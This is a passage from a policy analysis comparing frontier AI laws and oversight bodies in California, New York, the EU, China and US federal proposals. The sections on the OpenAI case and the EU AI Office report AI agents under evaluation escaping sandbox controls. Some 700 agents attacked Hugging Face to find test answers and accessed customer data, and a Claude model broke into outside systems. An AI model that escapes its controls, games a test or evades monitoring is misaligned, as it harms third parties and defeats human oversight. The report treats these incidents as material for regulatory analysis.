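The arrangement has advantages. The state doesn't need to know which tests are best, and it can hold companies to promises about risks that no legislator has thought of. A company will also find it hard to argue that a rule it wrote itself was unreasonable.

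But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose a rival of Larkfield's writes only that it "evaluates models for relevant risks as appropriate". If neither company runs the hacking test, Larkfield has broken its framework and the rival arguably hasn't. Larkfield's lawyers will notice this and will likely add more phrases like "as appropriate" to the next draft, so the public will learn less from it than from the first.

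The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that SB 53 doesn't even stop a company from saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop an existing promise by revising its framework, and must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Larkfield might therefore drop its testing promise on a Monday, let staff use the model on Tuesday and tell the public a few weeks later, although a court could decide that the previously published version still applied in the meantime.

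Companies do have some reasons to be specific. Customers, employees and reporters can compare frameworks, and a developer that has just removed a safety test has to explain itself in public. Omitting any of the ten topics from a framework is itself a violation. New York also requires slightly more than California. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general could cite that wording against an empty framework. Developers will probably each publish a single framework for the whole country, so New York's wording could also improve what Californians read. Someone would still have to decide how much detail is enough, and a judge who did so would be evaluating the content of the filing as well as the company's conduct.

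### Frontier models below the threshold

All three laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. In California and Illinois, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for good answers or actions). If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model, though neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

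The rule assumes that the most capable models took the most computing to train. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave strong evidence against that assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of Anthropic's Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do.

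A fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The law would cover a model that takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations this year, but not an equally capable and dangerous one that takes 5 × 10^25 next year. This can happen even if developers aren't trying to avoid the law, because training more efficiently saves them money.

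Anthropic would still be covered by the laws if it released smaller models, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. If its revenue is high enough, it must still publish a framework, but the framework only has to cover its frontier models. Transparency reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries also only have to cover frontier models. Under SB 53, as copied in AGORA, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving other models. A model below the threshold could therefore be among the best in the world and have no transparency report, unless its developer chose to publish one.

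SB 53's whistleblower protections extend to smaller models because that part of the law refers to "foundation models", a term with no computing threshold. A frontier developer's employee who works on these risks can warn the attorney general about a smaller model and still be protected from retaliation. Such employees may be California officials' most reliable source of information about dangerous models below the threshold.

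Outsiders also have trouble telling which models the law covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high. If a developer releases a model without a transparency report, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or had no duty to publish. DeVito and colleagues could tell which clinical trials had to report, because the trial registry contained the facts that determined this.

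The California Department of Technology has to send its first recommendations on the definitions to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It should look for definitions that developers can apply before training and that other people can verify, two aims that conflict to some extent. Developers can apply a computing threshold before training because they can budget a model's operations in advance, whereas they can't know how capable it will be until it exists. But a computing threshold is hard for other people to verify. Lowering it would cover more of the models that Kaplan described, along with older and weaker ones. A threshold based on capability would target the danger directly, but somebody would have to test each model to find out whether its developer had to file.

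Changing the definitions will also take time, because the final version of SB 53 leaves updates to the legislature. An early draft would have let the attorney general make them directly.

### "Trust but verify"

Supporters call California's approach "trust but verify", a phrase from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues explain in their 2026 guide to putting SB 53 into practice that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

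A report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The computing threshold illustrates this. It is one of the few technical details that legislators fixed in these laws, and it was out of date within about a year. If they had also written compulsory safety tests into SB 53, some of those tests would probably be obsolete by now.

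ARI accepts that SB 53 is a good first step but argues that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. It objects that the law lacks verification and doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on sale. The group expects the attorney general to act only in fairly egregious cases. It wants outside audits, minimum standards set by an agency, and emergency powers. It also quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient".

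The text of SB 53 supports ARI on verification, because the law doesn't let anyone inspect a developer, order a test or demand the records behind a summary. California's attorney general can investigate companies under other laws, but someone first has to give him a reason to. Bailey's argument is good against writing detailed rules into a statute but much weaker against audits, because an auditor who checks a company against its own current framework doesn't need the law to predict which tests will matter. Illinois has added verification without prescriptive rules.

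Ziosi and colleagues take a similar position. They call SB 53 a critical first step and write that California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Since their guide was finished, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### California's case against OpenAI

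The largest enforcement action so far began with a conspicuous incident. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that models under evaluation had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and promised better-isolated test environments and more monitoring.

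California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. On 30 September, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

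California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds that OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has ruled on these allegations.

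The complaint's first page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices by companies of every kind. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money and profits gained through the alleged violations, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The court orders could matter more than the money, and SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

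Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the suit, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. Investigators learned the total by asking, after a victim had made the attack public. OpenAI could have filed every report that SB 53 required without mentioning any of the incidents, unless one had killed or injured someone or otherwise qualified as a critical safety incident.

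## Bodies that judge frontier AI: the EU AI Office, China's filing system and the American proposals

The attack on Hugging Face that led California to sue OpenAI also gave the European Union its first real test of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Bonta had to rely on laws that cover all kinds of businesses, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has powers written for AI developers. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it and fine the company. China goes further by having officials test chatbots before the public may use them. In the United States, most of the proposals would leave the judging to private bodies, and no existing scheme lets its judges stop a release.

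### What the EU requires

The Act's rules for developers cover general-purpose AI models. Under the Commission's guidelines, these are models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Their developers must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

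Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, pose this risk, and the Commission can add smaller models to the category. Some of the Claude models that Kaplan described may therefore be covered in the EU but not in California. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by an American think tank, finds that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state does. For example, the EU counts large-scale manipulation and rights violations as risks.

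The Act doesn't say how many tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and those that don't sign have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

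That chapter requires a framework much like the ones developers publish in California, but the developer has to send it to the AI Office. For each new model, the developer also sends the Office a report that describes the tests and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. In both places the developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but in the EU an official can read the argument and act if they find it weak.

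CSIS notes that the Act doesn't require outside evaluators. The Code calls for them unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Deadlines for reporting a serious incident range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### From a request to a recall

Developers have owed these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now take four steps, and it doesn't always have to take them in order:

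1. It asks a company for documents or information. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.
2. It evaluates the model, using its own staff or independent experts. The law firm CMS wrote of the draft rules that the Commission could ask for source code, model weights and access to the computers that run the model.
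3. It requires the company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
4. It fines the company. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

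The Commission investigates the developer, decides the case and sets the fine, so the developer's protection comes from the procedure and the courts. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists the regulation's main parts, including the developer's right to answer preliminary findings in writing, its access to the Commission's file, and time limits on fines. A developer that loses can go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

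No official has to approve a model before its release. A developer can sell a model as soon as it has submitted its report, and the Office may find the flaws only after the model is in use. REACH has the same weakness, but the Commission, unlike ECHA, can itself fine companies.

### The AI Office's first four months

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than that. Developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the Office was very cooperative until August and now expects developers to have their documents ready.

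Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. They also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none, and the Commission wrote to those that had not published the required form or had ignored informal questions.

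The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Because it can't evaluate every model, it may often depend on them, as California's attorney general does.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not yet done any of these to a frontier model.

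The case against the two developers covers the OpenAI attack and an incident Anthropic disclosed, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked further questions, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

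Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Larkfield's incident involved an unreleased model, so if the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the Office could punish the company only for the models it sells. Under the Commission's reading, a developer with models on the market would have to take account of what goes wrong in its laboratory. No EU court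 has ruled on the question.

Another difficulty is that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing they used and how their models did on tests. Uuk describes this problem. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers also raise it in an open letter to EU leaders, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims and to use all its powers if the answers to its requests are poor. The Commission has the legal power to verify the claims, but by early December it had announced no compulsory evaluation of a model.

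### What the EU postponed, and what it added

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone the rules on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. It left the Office's powers over model developers on their original timetable, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had predicted when the omnibus was still a proposal.

The omnibus also gave the Commission more companies to supervise. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission is now the only enforcer for AI systems that run on their maker's own general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can inspect companies, make their commitments binding and impose penalties that build up until they comply.

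In October the Commission proposed procedures for such cases. It would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company could see the evidence only through outside advisers. This would protect other firms' secrets but make it harder for the company's own engineers to explain what they think the investigators have misunderstood. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

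### The public database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also creates a registry of AI systems with high-risk uses, which is separate from the AI Office's work on frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of these systems, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The maker of such a system enters its own name and contact details, what the system is for, a basic account of how it works, and the countries where it is on sale. Most of this is public, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the authorities can see.

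Nobody has to approve an entry, and an entry doesn't mean the system is safe. Makers have to meet the safety requirements separately, and in most cases they assess their own compliance. A job applicant could use the database to find out who made the software that rejected her, but not whether the decision was fair.

The database lists systems by their use, so a frontier model doesn't get its own entry. If a recruitment firm builds a sorting tool on Larkfield's model, the tool needs an entry, but that entry won't cover whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. Because the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, the registration duty will have little effect until they apply.

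### China: a filing that officials can refuse

Chinese regulations use the word *beian*, usually translated as "filing", for two procedures, one that is close to a registry and another that works like a licence.

China's filing system began as a registry. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video or news story, if the service can sway public opinion or mobilise people. A company must file within ten working days of launching the service, giving the type of algorithm, its own assessment of the security risks and a description for publication. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. Under the written rules, officials check that the filing is complete, and the service is already running while they do so. The CAC published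 its first list in August 2022, with 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The public can read the descriptions but not the self-assessments.

Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. They require a security assessment as well as a filing from any company that offers the public a chatbot or similar service with the same power over opinion. They say little about how the assessment works. In practice it has become an approval that a company needs before launch:

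1. The developer tests its model against a detailed official standard and writes up the results.
2. It sends them to the provincial office of the CAC with an account of its training data, its test questions and a way for officials to use the model.
3. Provincial officials put their own questions to the model and pass the case to the CAC in Beijing, which can test it again.
4. If the model passes, the CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch it. Products that use the model must display its name and filing number.

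The standard is far more specific than anything in the EU's Code. A national standards committee issued it as a technical document in early 2024, and a formal national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a developer had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The developer had to test the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Because a model that refused nearly everything could have passed both tests, the document also allowed a model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, some of them about Chinese politics and history.

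With numbers like these, officials can judge a model without a theory of how it works. They still have discretion, because someone has to decide whether each answer is acceptable. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The staff asked people at other companies and made some guesses, and after months the model passed on its second attempt.

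By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. Another 105 products had gone through a lighter local registration for apps that use an already filed model. The number of filed services passed 600 in late 2025. The lists show the service, the company and the date, but not test results or rejected applications, so nobody outside the government can work out how often officials reject filings.

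The regulator can order a company to correct its service, or suspend the service if the company doesn't comply or the case is serious. The generative AI rules have no appeal process of their own, but a company can try China's general procedures for reviewing official decisions, which usually means asking the CAC to reconsider before going to court. A developer that will need approval for its next model has a strong reason not to challenge a decision.

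China's system shows that a government can test models on a large scale before release. But its tests mostly cover what a model says and hardly cover what it can do, such as break into a computer system or evade monitoring. The generative AI rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally. China could therefore have stopped Larkfield from offering its model to the public, but under these rules Larkfield's staff could have used it without any filing.

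### Who could stop a release in the United States

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who judges | Could the judge stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style standards body | Proposed | An industry-funded body under government supervision | Not while it is voluntary; perhaps later |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House of Representatives | Private verifiers with a federal licence | No; they audit and report |
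| California's SB 813 | Failed | Private bodies accredited by the attorney general | No; certification would have limited lawsuits |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted | Up to five private verifiers approved by the state | No; certification helps a company in court |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | An auditor hired by the company | No; the auditor reports to the company's board |

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the first of these on 14 July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. A firm generally can't sell securities to the public without joining FINRA, which can fine or expel its members.

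Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says that participation would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

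Requiring developers to take part in an evaluation is weaker than requiring them to pass it. If Larkfield only has to take part, it could submit its model, receive a damning report and still release the model on day 31. The body would have given the government a month's warning, which would help if there were a security hole to fix, but it could not have stopped the release. If Larkfield has to pass, the body is issuing licences, and someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

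The 30-day period raises a similar problem. If the testers need more time, the developer either goes ahead without a verdict, as American manufacturers of new chemicals could before 2016, or has to wait, as those manufacturers do now.

FINRA's appeals process is one possible model for how a developer might challenge a decision. A brokerage firm that FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Lawyers dispute how much public power the Constitution lets a private body hold.

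Nguyen and colleagues think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they list many open questions, including who would pay for it, whether developers would have to give it access, and which findings would be secret. They suggest settling the secrecy rules before the first dangerous finding, with ratings made public, reports to the developer kept confidential, and details of what a model can do classified. They also want the body to certify a developer's processes and keep monitoring them, because a model can change after its test and the tests themselves are still immature. That would shift the body's work away from the 30 days before release, the focus of Hassabis's plan.

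### The case for private verifiers

Other American proposals rely on the independent verification organisations introduced at the start, which would compete for developers' business. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball. In Hadfield's version, which she calls "regulatory markets", the government says what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into a model law.

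Supporters share Bailey's worry that rules set in statute go out of date, and they doubt that officials know enough to write good ones. A private verifier can hire specialists and rewrite its tests when a new danger appears, without waiting for a legislature. Supporters also expect competition to push verifiers towards better and more current standards.

The argument about speed is strong, but the one about competition is weaker. Competition improves a product when buyers can recognize quality and want it. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could have a clean record for years. Developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, and LawAI argues that this rewards lenient ones. The government would have to judge the verifiers' work closely, so it would still need some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

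The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the fullest federal version. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill using the sponsors' summary. The bill would use the 10^26 threshold but let officials change it by rule, so changes would not have to wait for new legislation as they do in California. Large developers would publish a framework, follow it and report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports.

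An under secretary in the Department of Commerce would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, as ARI wants. The very largest developers would also have to hire verifiers, licensed by the under secretary, to assess how they govern, monitor and reduce risk. The verifiers would report to federal overseers, so the government would judge developers mostly through the verifiers it licenses. Neither Restrepo nor LawAI describes a power to hold back a model.

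The bill went to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The same deadline applies to a Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, which would give the work to a public body. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that the Senate bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

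States have mostly tried to encourage verification rather than require it. California's SB 813 offered the largest reward. A developer that met the standards of an accredited private body would have been protected from lawsuits over harm its models caused. If criminals had used Larkfield's model to shut down a hospital and the patients had sued, a certificate might have let Larkfield defeat the claim without a court deciding whether it had been careful, because the verifier's judgement would have largely replaced the court's. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

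Connecticut's version is milder. A law passed in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate would help Larkfield defend itself, but the patients could still sue and try to show that the verifier had missed something. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. Illinois requires audits and gives developers no legal shield in return.

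### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The federal government already tests some models before release, but only when developers agree. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. The Trump administration considered going further in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A senior White House adviser spoke of releasing such models only after they had "been proven safe", but the executive order that followed in June created a voluntary programme.

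In the same month, however, the government used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who wasn't a US citizen. The government could therefore restrict a frontier model without any AI safety law.

In September, after several more developers had disclosed escapes during testing, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control in the two-page document:

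- controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text says governments may eventually want to make the measures law.

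On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their first board reviews by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

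## Lawsuits and constitutional limits on each kind of body

Companies have little reason to sue over the White House Accord, because it doesn't bind them. Once a law binds Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, it will have more grounds to challenge an adjudicator than to challenge a registry. But a challenge to a registry can succeed sooner, because a court can suspend a filing requirement before anyone has filed.

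### Forcing a company to speak

The First Amendment protects companies' right to stay silent as well as their right to speak. When a company challenges a disclosure requirement, American courts choose among three tests, and the choice often decides the case.

| Test | What the government must show | Where courts tend to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim | Plain, uncontroversial facts about what a company sells |
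| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule directly serves a substantial interest and goes little further than it needs to | Other commercial speech |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule serves a compelling interest and no milder rule would do | Political, ideological and other non-commercial speech |

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court set out the easiest test for a disclosure requirement to meet. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let the state discipline him for the omission because Ohio wanted only a plain fact about his own services. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California had required certain anti-abortion pregnancy clinics to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. California lost because the notice described somebody else's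 services and the subject was controversial.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since decided several cases that bear on AI laws. One of them, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The judges held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) quotes their reasoning that a company's view of what counts as misinformation is sensitive, protected speech, and that writing this view into a content policy doesn't make it commercial.

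A year later, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to tell a state agency their costs, profits and reasons for raising a price by 10% or more. The court treated these reports as commercial speech because they concerned particular products on the market, and found that the law survived intermediate scrutiny.

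The judges also distinguished between reporting to an agency and speaking to the public. Businesses send the government thousands of routine reports, such as tax returns, without anyone thinking the businesses have endorsed a message. The judges cited a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court stopped North Carolina from making professional fundraisers tell donors, while asking for money, how much of the money raised had reached the charities. The Court suggested that the state could instead publish the fundraisers' financial forms itself.

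This distinction slightly favours a true registry over California's system, which requires developers to post their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites. The public could read the same text either way, but a developer that files with an agency has a weaker argument that the state is compelling it to speak.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The leading case on AI disclosure concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a general summary of the data used to develop their models. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted material. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

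PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling of 4 March 2026, in which federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He agreed that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could therefore sue. He found that the law requires disclosure directly to the public, but he also classed the required disclosure as commercial speech because the training data summaries help people choose between models. He thought xAI's argument that consumers could learn nothing useful from the summaries strained credulity.

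The judge also rejected xAI's claim that the law was too vague to follow, pointing out that the company used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint. Developers may raise a similar objection to New York's requirement that they describe their safety practices "in detail".

Judge Bernal still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, and he had little evidence on whether California could have asked for less. xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse his refusal. The court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

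Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for suing and might delay new laws. California's allies in the case think the state will probably win, and the record so far supports that view. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their summaries without going to court. But xAI (2026) has also filed a Supreme Court brief supporting the drug companies' petition against the Oregon ruling, arguing that compelled speech should typically face strict scrutiny. If the justices adopted that view, many ordinary registers outside AI would also be vulnerable to legal challenge.

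### Facts and opinions on the same form

On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished between two California climate laws in a way that matters a great deal for the design of an AI registry. One law required companies with revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other required companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report on their financial risks from climate change.

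The Ninth Circuit let California collect figures on emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority saw these as facts that investors could use, much like a product warning, and noted that no company had to "attribute culpability" for its emissions. California probably can't demand figures on emissions by a company's suppliers and customers, which the company would often have to estimate.

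The judges also found the whole risk-reporting law probably unconstitutional. The law required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The majority thought this forced companies to take positions on a contested political subject. The ruling is preliminary, one of the three judges partly dissented, and WilmerHale expects further appeals.

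A form on which Larkfield reports when it finished each promised test, or how long its models run without a human steering them, resembles the emissions figures. A form on which it must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable is more like the climate-risk report, because Larkfield has to predict rare events and then say how much danger society should tolerate. The frontier AI laws require many answers of the second kind. The framework required by New York, for instance, must define the developer's own thresholds for potentially catastrophic capabilities.

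The states could reasonably reply that Larkfield's assessment concerns its own product, and that plane crashes or chemical leaks are closer comparisons than national climate policy. They could also cite *Stolfi*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a demand for a written explanation of price rises, over a dissent that called it non-commercial speech. The summary of risk from internal use may be the hardest document to defend, since it describes models that nobody can buy. Keeping it confidential wouldn't necessarily protect it from challenge, because in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) the court applied strict scrutiny to confidential reports in which online services had to assess how they might harm children.

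A legally questionable field in a registry can also put the valid ones at risk. In the climate case, a lower court must now decide whether California can separate the supply-chain rule from the rest of the emissions law. If it can't, the state could lose the factual figures that the Ninth Circuit has just allowed it to collect. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting requirements to report plain facts and requirements to report judgements in separate sections, and stating that each section remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

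### Trade secrets and records requests

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a trade secret can count as property. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), arose from a system much like REACH. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the EPA safety data that had cost it more than $23.6 million to produce. The EPA could publish some of this data and use it when considering rivals' applications.

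The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had filed its data. From 1972 to 1978, the law promised confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data filed in those years could be a taking that required payment. After 1978, companies knew that the EPA might disclose their data and chose to file it in exchange for permission to sell their products, so disclosure was not a taking. A registry is therefore much safer from takings claims if it announces what it will publish before companies submit their data.

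California's training-data law applies retroactively to models released since 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this could strengthen xAI's property claim. Judge Bernal rejected the claim at the preliminary stage because xAI relied mostly on hypotheticals and did not show that its own datasets were unusual. Sokhansanj adds that SB 53 carries less risk because developers can redact trade secrets and the state omits them from its public reports.

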